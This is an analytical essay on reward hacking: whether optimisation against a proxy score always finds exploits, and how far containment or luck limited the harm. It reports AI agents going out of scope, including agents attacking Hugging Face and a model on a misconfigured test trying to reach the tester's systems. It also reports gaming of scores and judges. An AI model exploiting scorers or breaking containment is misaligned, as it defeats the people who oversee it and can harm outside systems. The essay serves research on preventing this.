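# Does hard optimisation always find the exploit, and how far does luck in containment limit the harm?

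## The claim, its terms and the argument step by step

Designers of AI systems can rarely measure what they want directly. Instead they write a score that stands in for it, such as the points in a game or the number of tests a program passes, and push the system to raise that score. Often the system does what they intended, but sometimes it finds an unintended way to raise the score. In a computer game the result is a curiosity, but when models use real tools on real networks it can be a break-in, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

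The first question is whether hard optimisation always leads a model to an unintended route when that route takes less effort, or whether the outcome depends on how developers train, instruct and test the model. The second is how far barriers that worked, rather than luck, limited the harm in incidents that did little.

In a 2020 blog post, the AI laboratory DeepMind gave the example of a student who is rewarded for right answers on homework and copies them from a classmate. The teacher wants the student to learn, but the mark depends only on the answers, so the student can get a good mark without learning. Suppose also that the classmate's notebook is within reach, that copying takes ten minutes while the exercises take an evening, and that nobody compares the two notebooks. If any one of these facts changes, the student may well do the exercises.

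### Terms

The *intended solution* is the way its designers meant a task to be solved. For the student, that is working through the exercises. The *proxy* is the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, in this case the mark. An *exploit* is any route other than the intended solution that the scorer counts as success. Security engineers also use the word for an attack on faulty software. The fault is called a *software vulnerability*, and a model can use an exploit in this report's sense without attacking one. *Reward hacking* is earning a high score through an exploit, whether in training or in a test.

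A model can exploit a test without intending to cheat. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman define cheating by the gap between what a test is meant to measure and how its makers built it. A companion page, NIST's *Background* (2025), adds that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or should have understood. The same action can therefore be an exploit in one test and the intended solution in another.

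*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts actions that fall outside the task's scope or break its rules in pursuit of a shortcut, whether or not they succeed. This is closer to an *out-of-scope action*, one on systems or people that the task did not authorise the model to touch, than to an exploit. The two notions overlap, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot that pads its answers because graders like length is using an exploit but stays within scope. An agent that attacks the wrong machine and gains nothing from it has gone out of scope without using an exploit.

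A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. *Containment* is the wider term for all the barriers, technical and human, that keep those actions from causing harm beyond the test or task. *Containment luck* is the extent to which a harmless outcome depended on conditions that nobody had arranged for safety and that could easily have been different.

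One of AISI's own cases shows the difference between containment and containment luck. Its cybersecurity tests are *capture-the-flag exercises*, in which a model must retrieve a secret string from a target machine. One test was misconfigured, which made it an *impossible task*, a task with no intended solution within the rules. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no leak or damage. By AISI's account, it could have succeeded against less securely built systems, so what prevented harm was containment, a barrier built to keep intruders out. If the attempt had failed only because the outside service happened to be down that day, the outcome would have looked just as harmless, but it would have been containment luck.

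### Where the optimisation happens

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours higher scores. It can come from training updates, selection among outputs, or a long search within one run. A flaw in the scorer has different consequences in each case.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks by trial and error in a *training environment*, which is a task with an automatic scorer. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make behaviour that scored well more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases, retells the most famous example of an exploit. Researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the in-game score as its reward. The agent circled in a lagoon without finishing the course, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught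 fire, but scored on average 20 percent above human players. The parameter changes remain after training, so an exploit learned this way can appear in any later run.

Selection can make a system return an exploit almost every time without changing the model. A developer draws many outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one output in 200 is an exploit which the scorer ranks above everything else. The best of $n$ draws is that exploit with probability $1-(1-0.005)^n$, which is 0.5 percent for a single draw, 39 percent for 100 draws and over 99 percent for 1,000. The figure of one in 200 comes from a numerical illustration in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), where the top-scoring output has a true value of 0.1 on a scale from zero to one.

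Search within one run is the most recent of these to become important. An agent working on a long task may try hundreds of approaches, reading each result and trying something different after a failure. AISI observed models attempting more than one kind of cheating in a single run. Wahi also describes a related case where an automatic process rewrote a model's standing instructions to suit a second model that acted as judge. One rewrite adopted vocabulary the judge model favoured, which raised its pass rate for the first model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The first model's actual job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not change.

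These are easy to confuse. An exploit in a finished model's run does not prove that training rewarded it, because the model may have found it by searching. Capping the number of draws also does not change a habit the model has already learned in training.

### The premises

The suspicion that optimisation and exploits belong together is at least ten years old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a learning system as standing in an adversarial relationship with its own reward function. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, go further and call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising against a compressed version of what people want. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

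1. The score omits something the designers want.
2. Some route scores well without that thing.
3. The search can reach that route.
4. The route is cheaper than the intended solution.
5. Nothing in the system counts against taking it.

If all five hold, the search ends in the exploit.

Few would dispute that, for any task of interest, the score omits something the designers want. Often they have no choice. Dharna and colleagues give the example of the dungeon game NetHack, where agents achieve the real goal so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches them nothing, so researchers reward the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents then stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

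But an omission does not by itself create a way to exploit it. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising it does no damage. Whether an exploit exists depends on the whole environment as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would have been unlikely to learn to circle if the designers had placed the targets a little differently, or if the track had not included a lagoon.

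Whether optimisation finds an exploit depends partly on the algorithm. DeepMind noted that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended solution. Better algorithms can therefore make a harmless flaw in a score harmful. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives some idea of what current methods can find. It describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated society, which was played by a second model. Without being told to look for loopholes, the trained model rediscovered regulatory loopholes that real institutions had already closed. Since those loopholes are historical, the model may have met them in the text it first learned from. The experiment is therefore better evidence that optimisation brings out loopholes the model already knew than that it invents new ones.

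The clearest case of an exploit taking less effort than the intended behaviour is an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red. Its programmer rewarded it for every new screen, hoping that it would explore. It left the first room, went outdoors, and stopped in front of some animated flowers and water. Their constant small changes counted as new screens and were, in the programmer's words, "much easier to farm" than a journey to the next town. Wang and colleagues generalise from this kind of case and hold that optimisation moves towards a scorer's blind spots because high scores take less computation to reach there. This tendency is plausible, but it doesn't always hold, since when a task is easy, doing it as intended may well take less computation than finding a hole in the scorer.

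Developers have the most control over the requirement that nothing counts against the exploit. The boat race met this requirement trivially because the agent had only a score, and no part of the system marked circling as wrong. A present-day language model has instructions, often a monitor that reads its actions, and earlier training that may have made it averse to cheating. Any of these can count against an exploit. Most of the disagreement about the claim is over how much they count, which is an empirical question.

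### Three versions of the conclusion

People who say that optimisation finds the exploit may mean any of three things.

The strongest version of the claim is that hard optimisation always finds an exploit. The Pokémon agent already casts doubt on this. After its programmer raised the threshold for what counted as a new screen, the agent stopped getting reward from the flowers and explored the map instead. A defender can answer that some other exploit remained and that a harder search would have found it. That reply relies on theorems about whether an exploit always exists, such as those in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). But an exploit can exist without a search finding it.

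A more careful version holds that exploits are found whenever all five premises are true. This is close to a truism, because if "cheaper" and "counts against" cover everything that moves the search, a search that favours the better option will take it. But "can reach" has to mean within the search's budget. Wahi separates the behaviours a method could in principle produce from those a particular optimiser discovers, and a "cheaper" exploit stays unused if the search doesn't find it in the time available. With that change, the conditional version is true, and it is useful because it shows that a developer can intervene by making any one premise false.

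The weakest version of the claim is only that exploits become more likely as optimisation pressure rises. This is a statistical claim, so it is compatible with thousands of clean runs and can fail in particular cases, as it does for the proxy that is off by a constant. It is also about pressure, not capability. AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability across the models it tested, and attributes the differences largely to how developers had trained them. NIST, however, cites a study with deliberately impossible benchmarks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Neither result settles whether pressure makes exploits more likely, because both compare finished models that differ in many ways besides the pressure applied in training.

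People often cite evidence for the weakest version of the claim as if it supported the strongest. DeepMind had gathered around 60 examples of exploits by 2020. Collectors pick such cases because they are striking, and people rarely write up runs in which an agent does what its designers intended, so the lists prove that exploits happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

### What a route is worth

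A small calculation shows how cost and counterweights interact. Let success be worth 1, and let the value of a route be its chance of success, minus the effort it takes, minus the chance of being caught times the penalty:

$$V = p - c - qF$$

Economists model law-breaking in much the same way. The AI model need not do this calculation or any other, because training that reinforces whatever earned reward can produce behaviour that looks as if the model had done it. Wang and Huang base their proof on the same "as if" reading.

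Suppose the intended solution succeeds with probability 0.6, requires 0.3 units of effort and carries no risk of punishment. Its value is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The exploit succeeds with probability 0.9, requires 0.1 units of effort and has a 0.2 chance of discovery. With a penalty of 1, the exploit's value is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, twice that of the intended solution. With a penalty of 3, its value falls to 0.2, which is less than that of the intended solution. The two are equal at a penalty of 2.5.

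If the task is now made impossible, trying the intended solution still takes effort but can't succeed, so it is worth −0.3. Giving up is worth 0, and the exploit is still worth 0.2. The exploit is again the best option, even though the same penalty deterred it when the task could be solved.

| Situation | Intended solution | Exploit | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, penalty 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
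| Solvable task, penalty 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Impossible task, penalty 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Impossible task, penalty 3, honest stop earns 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The exploit can be the better option even when the intended solution is possible. At a penalty of 3, this happens once the intended solution's chance of success drops below 0.5, so a task that is harder than its designers thought is enough. A model's good behaviour on a hundred solvable tasks therefore shows that the exploit was the worse option on those tasks, but is little evidence of how the model will behave on a misconfigured one.

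Designers can repair the impossible case in several ways. A penalty above 4 makes the exploit worth less than giving up. Better detection can do the same. With the penalty at 3, raising the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the exploit's value to −0.1. Designers can also reward an honest stop, meaning a report that the model could not do the task within the rules. In the example, the reward has to be more than 0.2 to beat the exploit, and less than 0.3 or the model would do better to stop on solvable tasks too. A designer who does not know the true numbers could easily miss this narrow range.

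The same arithmetic applies to factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up answers partly because the usual grading rewards a guess over an admission of uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that abstaining always earns zero, while any guess with some chance of being right earns more than zero on average. Rewarding abstention seems to help, at least on factual questions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers significantly without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But the alternative to abstaining in these studies was a bad guess, not a break-in, so it is an inference from the shared arithmetic that the same reward would restrain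 an agent with tools.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Theorems can support the step from an incomplete score to a route that profits from it, but they cannot show that a given search will find that route. Training experiments can test whether a model reaches an exploit and how optimisation pressure affects this, because the experimenter can plant an exploit, vary the reward and watch whether the model learns to use it. Tests of finished models can provide evidence about the effort an exploit takes and whatever counts against using it, provided that the tester varies the rules, the difficulty or the oversight while holding the rest fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate when reporting such tests. It asks testers to state how many independent runs they made, whether the model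 could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole. An incident report shows that a model reached an out-of-scope route at least once under real conditions, but it seldom gives the number of similar runs in which nothing happened. A *replay*, which restarts a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with one detail changed, can supply that missing rate, but only for the situation it reconstructs. None of the five premises addresses whether containment or luck kept the harm small, so evidence on that question has to come from the barriers themselves and from research on near misses in other fields.

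## Whether an exploit always exists: the theorems

Theorems bear most directly on the premise that some route scores well without the thing the designers want. Skalse and colleagues made the question precise by asking it about policies. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions, so a trained model follows one policy and each training update replaces it with a slightly different one. A *reward function* gives every policy a value $J$, the total reward it collects on average. One reward function, the true reward, expresses what the designers want, and the other is the proxy. The two are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

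$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are *unhackable*.

Their example is a household robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy pays only for the attic. Three of the robot's policies are enough to see the problem:

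| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward, so these reward functions are hackable. A robot that starts out idle and learns to clean the attic gains on both. Both robots end up with the same policy under the same proxy, so whether optimising the proxy lowers the true reward depends on the starting policy.

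If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, the two reward functions become unhackable, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth only 1, which is never enough to outweigh a difference of a whole room in the proxy. Roughly, an omission is harmless when everything left out is together worth no more than any single thing included.

### Large and small sets of policies

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random instead of making a fixed decision about each room. Suppose it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. This policy's proxy value and true value are both 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

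Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Suppose the available policies contain an *open set*, roughly a policy together with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically (they are *equivalent*) or if one of them gives every policy the same value (it is *trivial*). This is because a policy's value depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each situation, so each non-trivial reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises the policy's value under one reward function and lowers it under the other, and in an open set every small step is available.

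The theorem still applies if we consider only well-trained policies, whether that means all policies within a small margin of the best proxy score or all nearly deterministic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a result that also covers agents planning with a faulty model of their environment.

A language model may not meet the theorem's condition. A network has far fewer parameters than there are situations it could face, so the policies it can represent may form a thin surface within the space of all policies, with no open set inside it. Skalse and colleagues have no general answer for infinite sets of this kind, but they give one example where a useful unhackable proxy exists and one where none does.

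For finite sets of policies, they prove the more encouraging result that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their original statement required only that two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. The condition fails for three policies that clean the attic never, half the time and always. Any reward function that rewards or penalises cleaning the attic ranks them in that order or in reverse, so a proxy must rank them the same way as the true reward, reverse the ranking or score all three equally. It cannot tie just two of them and otherwise agree with the true reward. The correction is minor, since realistic sets of policies rarely line up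 like this.

The finite theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but a designer can easily pick an unsafe one. The proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms and the one that rewards cleaning only the attic apply to the same eight ways of cleaning the house, but only the first is safe.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem on open sets establishes only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and Skalse and colleagues themselves warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". People often take the theorem to mean that every imperfect proxy will be hacked, and the wording of later papers encourages this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* at one point calls reward hacking "inevitable" on such sets.

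A lopsided proxy for the robot shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 3 for cleaning the attic and 1 for each of the other rooms, while the owner still values all three equally. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy value of 3 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a value of 2 on both, so the reward functions are hackable. But the policy with the highest proxy value is to clean the whole house, which is also what the owner wants most, so harder optimisation makes a clean house more likely.

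The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but would do great good. Skalse and colleagues say an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet the existence of a policy that does so helps make a dishwashing proxy hackable. They also cite experiments in which Pan and others deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

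Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the condition for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive" and define reward hacking by its outcome. They start from a *base policy*, the kind of behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. By this definition, an idle robot that learns to clean the attic is not reward hacking.

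Size is a further gap, because a reversal by one part in a million makes two reward functions hackable just as a large one does. Small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, a point that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists among its limitations. For agents with a faulty model of their environment, it offers a graded result that counts only reversals larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If each step earns between 0 and 1, and the faulty model misjudges the probability of any next event by at most $\delta$, then no such reversal can occur as long as the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

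$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With an error of one percentage point and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. This result covers only errors in predicting what will happen, so errors in the reward require a separate result.

So the theorem on open sets supports, in a very general way, the premise that a higher-scoring but worse route exists, but it doesn't support the premises about reach, cost and counterweights.

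### When the omitted things compete for resources

The robot with the lopsided proxy did no harm because nothing stopped it from cleaning every room. Suppose instead that the attic takes as long to clean as the other two rooms together, and the battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two. The robot can now earn 3 on the proxy by cleaning the attic, or 2 by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. If it fully optimises the proxy, it cleans the attic, and the owner gets 1 instead of 2.

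Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build a model around this kind of competition. The world has several attributes that the designers care about, a physical constraint limits how much of them it can hold in total, and the proxy counts only some of them. Their example is a site that recommends content. The designers value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts out strong on diversity and well-being:

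| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation improves the site at first, because revenue and engagement were neglected, but then makes it worse than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes.

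Even so, the final state need not be worse than the start. A site that began with 1 on each attribute would have gone from a true value of 4 to 14.1. For a loss to be guaranteed, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which is typical where returns diminish. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Optimisation will then end below any given level of true value if that attribute's minimum is low enough.

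These theorems support two premises, that a bad route exists and that it is easy to take, since neglecting the omitted attributes frees the resources that raise the score. They assume the remaining premises, that the system eventually reaches the highest possible proxy value and that nothing in it responds to the designers' real preferences. The result changes when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax these assumptions. If the system has to hold the omitted attributes constant, and the proxy values the others as the designers do, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. Designers can also improve outcomes step by step if they keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided that the system changes the world slowly and wastes nothing.

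### When effort goes unmeasured

Wang and Huang apply similar reasoning to an agent's own effort. A piece of work has $N$ qualities, the evaluation measures only $K$ of them, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them with diminishing returns. It behaves as if it gave each quality a weight. If $w_i$ is the designers' weight for quality $i$ and $r_i$ is the evaluator's, the agent's weight is

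$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if measured}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if unmeasured}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the designers' aims. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they would under the best allocation, and usually get less. When they get less, the work as a whole is worth less to the designers than the same effort could have made it.

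Suppose a programming task has two equally important qualities: the code passes its tests, which the evaluator measures, and people can read it, which the evaluator ignores. There are 10 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 5 and 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the evaluator's weight for the tests is 1, the agent spends 8 units on the tests and 2 on readability. Effort on readability falls by 60 percent, but total value falls by only about 5 percent, from 4.47 to 4.24. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the loss is about 23 percent.

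Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, though most people would call it cutting corners. In the model, effort and quality cannot fall below zero, so the worst an agent can do is neglect something entirely. A break-in fits the model only if staying within scope counts as a quality that takes effort, and even then the theorem does not give the size of the shortfall.

The central idea comes from economics, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort towards those that are easier to measure. Baker showed in 1992 that incentives distort behaviour when performance measures track the real goal imperfectly. Wang and Huang add that developers can often inspect an AI system's reward model, and so could calculate before release which qualities the system is likely to neglect.

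Wang and Huang present their assumptions as ones that no alignment researcher could deny, but much of their conclusion depends on two of them. The first is that $\lambda$ is above zero. An agent that had fully adopted the designers' aims would show no distortion, and how close training can bring a model to that is an empirical question. The second is that the evaluator sees some qualities and misses the rest altogether. In the model, the designers' objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so an evaluator that reported exactly this number would produce the best allocation. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score loses the most information, but such a score, like the proxy that is off by a constant, does no damage if it ranks outcomes correctly. Nobody has such an evaluator for open-ended work, so the practical worry remains, but it depends on the errors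 evaluators actually make, and counting dimensions doesn't show what those are.

Their result on tools has the same weakness. They assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that pairs of tools add more because one tool's output can be the wrong input for another. If every pair adds at least one, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 50 tools give at least 1,275. An evaluation team that checks five qualities per tool would then cover at most 91 percent of them with 10 tools and at most 20 percent with 50. This is a good reason to expect testing to fall behind as agents gain tools, but lower coverage leads to bad behaviour only where the unchecked qualities include something worth exploiting.

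Wang and Huang also consider agents that put effort into making their own evaluation less accurate, which is closer to tampering. They conjecture, without a complete proof, that agents start doing this above some threshold of capability.

### Compression as a hypothesis

In their survey, Wang and colleagues base their claim that reward hacking is inevitable on the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. *Compression* reduces many human aims to a simple score, so very different behaviours, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one, can receive the same score. *Amplification* is the pressure that pushes a model towards behaviours for which the score is wrong. *Co-adaptation* occurs when developers retrain the model and the evaluator in response to each other, and the two come to share blind spots.

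The hypothesis is useful for organising known cases, but it is not a theorem. Wahi, who builds on it, objects that compression is "not, by itself, proof that hacking must occur". The proof example supports the objection. If a valid and a fabricated proof earn the same mark, the score does not favour either. A model would favour the fabricated one only if it is easier to produce and nothing else counts against it.

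### From worse work to catastrophe

None of these results implies that an exploit will be severe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known reward hacking is benign and state separate conditions under which it would not be. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set lower than what an agent that knew nothing about the world or the designers' wishes would achieve.

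Such an ignorant agent is useless but safe. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and stays there. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score would be far more dangerous, because it could rearrange the world to raise that score. Under their conditions, an extremely capable agent with almost any fixed consequentialist objective causes a catastrophe unless the designers convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

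Under the theorem, then, an imperfect score does not produce severe harm unless the agent is also competent. The theorem also assumes that the search succeeds. The agent in the proof knows its true environment and follows the policy that scores highest there, whereas a real training run yields whatever policy it has reached when it stops.

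## Whether more pressure always reaches it: the theory of over-optimisation

Even if an exploit outscores everything else, a search has to find it. When a developer keeps the best of many attempts, finding a rarer exploit seems only to take more attempts. If the exploit turns up in one attempt in 1,000, it will be the best of 100 attempts 9.5 percent of the time, the best of 1,000 attempts 63 percent of the time, and the best of 10,000 attempts over 99.99 percent of the time.

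The conclusion these figures suggest, that enough pressure always reaches the exploit, depends on assumptions that can fail. One is that the model can produce the exploit. Selection can only return what the model has written, so it never finds an exploit with probability zero, however many attempts the developer draws. Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so a strict zero is rare. But the probability can still be too small to matter in practice. If the model writes the exploit once in a trillion attempts, a best-of-10,000 selection will return it about once in 100 million selections.

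The exploit must also score higher than everything else. Otherwise, more pressure can first raise the chance of selecting the exploit and then lower it. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is the exploit and one in 100 is an excellent intended solution that beats it. The chance of selecting the exploit is 0.1 percent with one attempt and 3.5 percent with 100, but it falls to 0.003 percent with 1,000, because by then an excellent solution has almost certainly turned up.

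If a scorer only records a pass or a fail, an exploit can tie with the intended solution but not beat it. Suppose one attempt in ten passes as intended and one in 1,000 passes through an exploit. If the developer picks at random among the passing attempts, the chance of picking an exploit is about 1 percent, whether there were 100 attempts or 10,000. On an impossible task, no attempt can pass as intended, so every pass is an exploit.

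Finally, a filter may remove exploits before selection. If it catches all of them, the inference fails. If it catches 99 percent, it cuts a rate of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The best of 10,000 is then an exploit about 9.5 percent of the time, the same as the best of 100 without the filter.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Economists have a general name for proxies that fail under pressure. Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

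- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for its errors. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team drafts players on height alone, and so gets players who are less good than their height suggests.
- *Extremal*: pressure pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds above their design limit, so the highest readings no longer indicate how much damage to expect.
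- *Causal*: changing the proxy does not change the goal, because the link between them ran through something else. A teacher who alters the marks does not make the students learn more.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims works on the proxy. The British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the regressional effect is unavoidable whenever a proxy is inexact, and in its simplest form it is also the mildest. Players chosen for their height are worse than their height suggests, but still better than players chosen at random. So Goodhart's law does not imply that optimising a proxy is worse than not optimising it.

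### When very large errors are common

How much the regressional effect matters depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the scorer's error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which formally means that

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

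Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed case.

The table below shows the difference, calculated with $V$ normally distributed (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the error independent of $V$. In the middle column, the error has the same normal distribution as $V$. In the right-hand column, it follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces far more extreme values.

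| Score of the output | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, the expected true value is half the score, so it always rises with the score, although scores as high as 20 practically never occur. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected true value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls back towards zero, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the first case a weak Goodhart's law and the second a strong one, in which score and true value are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

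Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this to the training of language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually add a penalty that pulls the language model back towards its starting point, the *base model*. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

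$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. The hope is that the scorer's errors stay small near the base model, so that a model that stays close to it cannot exploit them much.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails for heavy tails. If $Q$ is any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) < \varepsilon$. They extend the result from score distributions to language models. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, a model can have an average score as high as you like and almost zero KL divergence from the base model, yet have no more true value than the base model.

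A tiny change to a model can have a large effect on its average score. Suppose the base model's chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. If the model is changed so that one output in 10,000 has an error above 100,000, its average score rises by 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.0024. If instead one output in 100 million has an error above ten billion, the average score rises by 150 and the divergence falls to about 0.0000005. The average true value stays the same as long as the change makes these outputs more likely only because of their errors, and the errors are independent of true value.

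The opposite result holds if errors and true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. The true value of the best-scoring model then grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty towards zero, so hard optimisation against a flawed score does not always end badly.

The catastrophic result is weaker than its name suggests, because it proves that bad models exist near the base model but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the score and the divergence will more likely grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider a collapse more likely when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value. Once the average score is large, a model under this cap raises its score more by sacrificing quality for more extreme rare exploits than by improving its ordinary answers.

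They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of tens of thousands of sampled texts looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, with one ambiguous case. A targeted search for high-scoring texts also found nothing dangerous. A model that produced the best text found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a large KL divergence of about 13. Both reward models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

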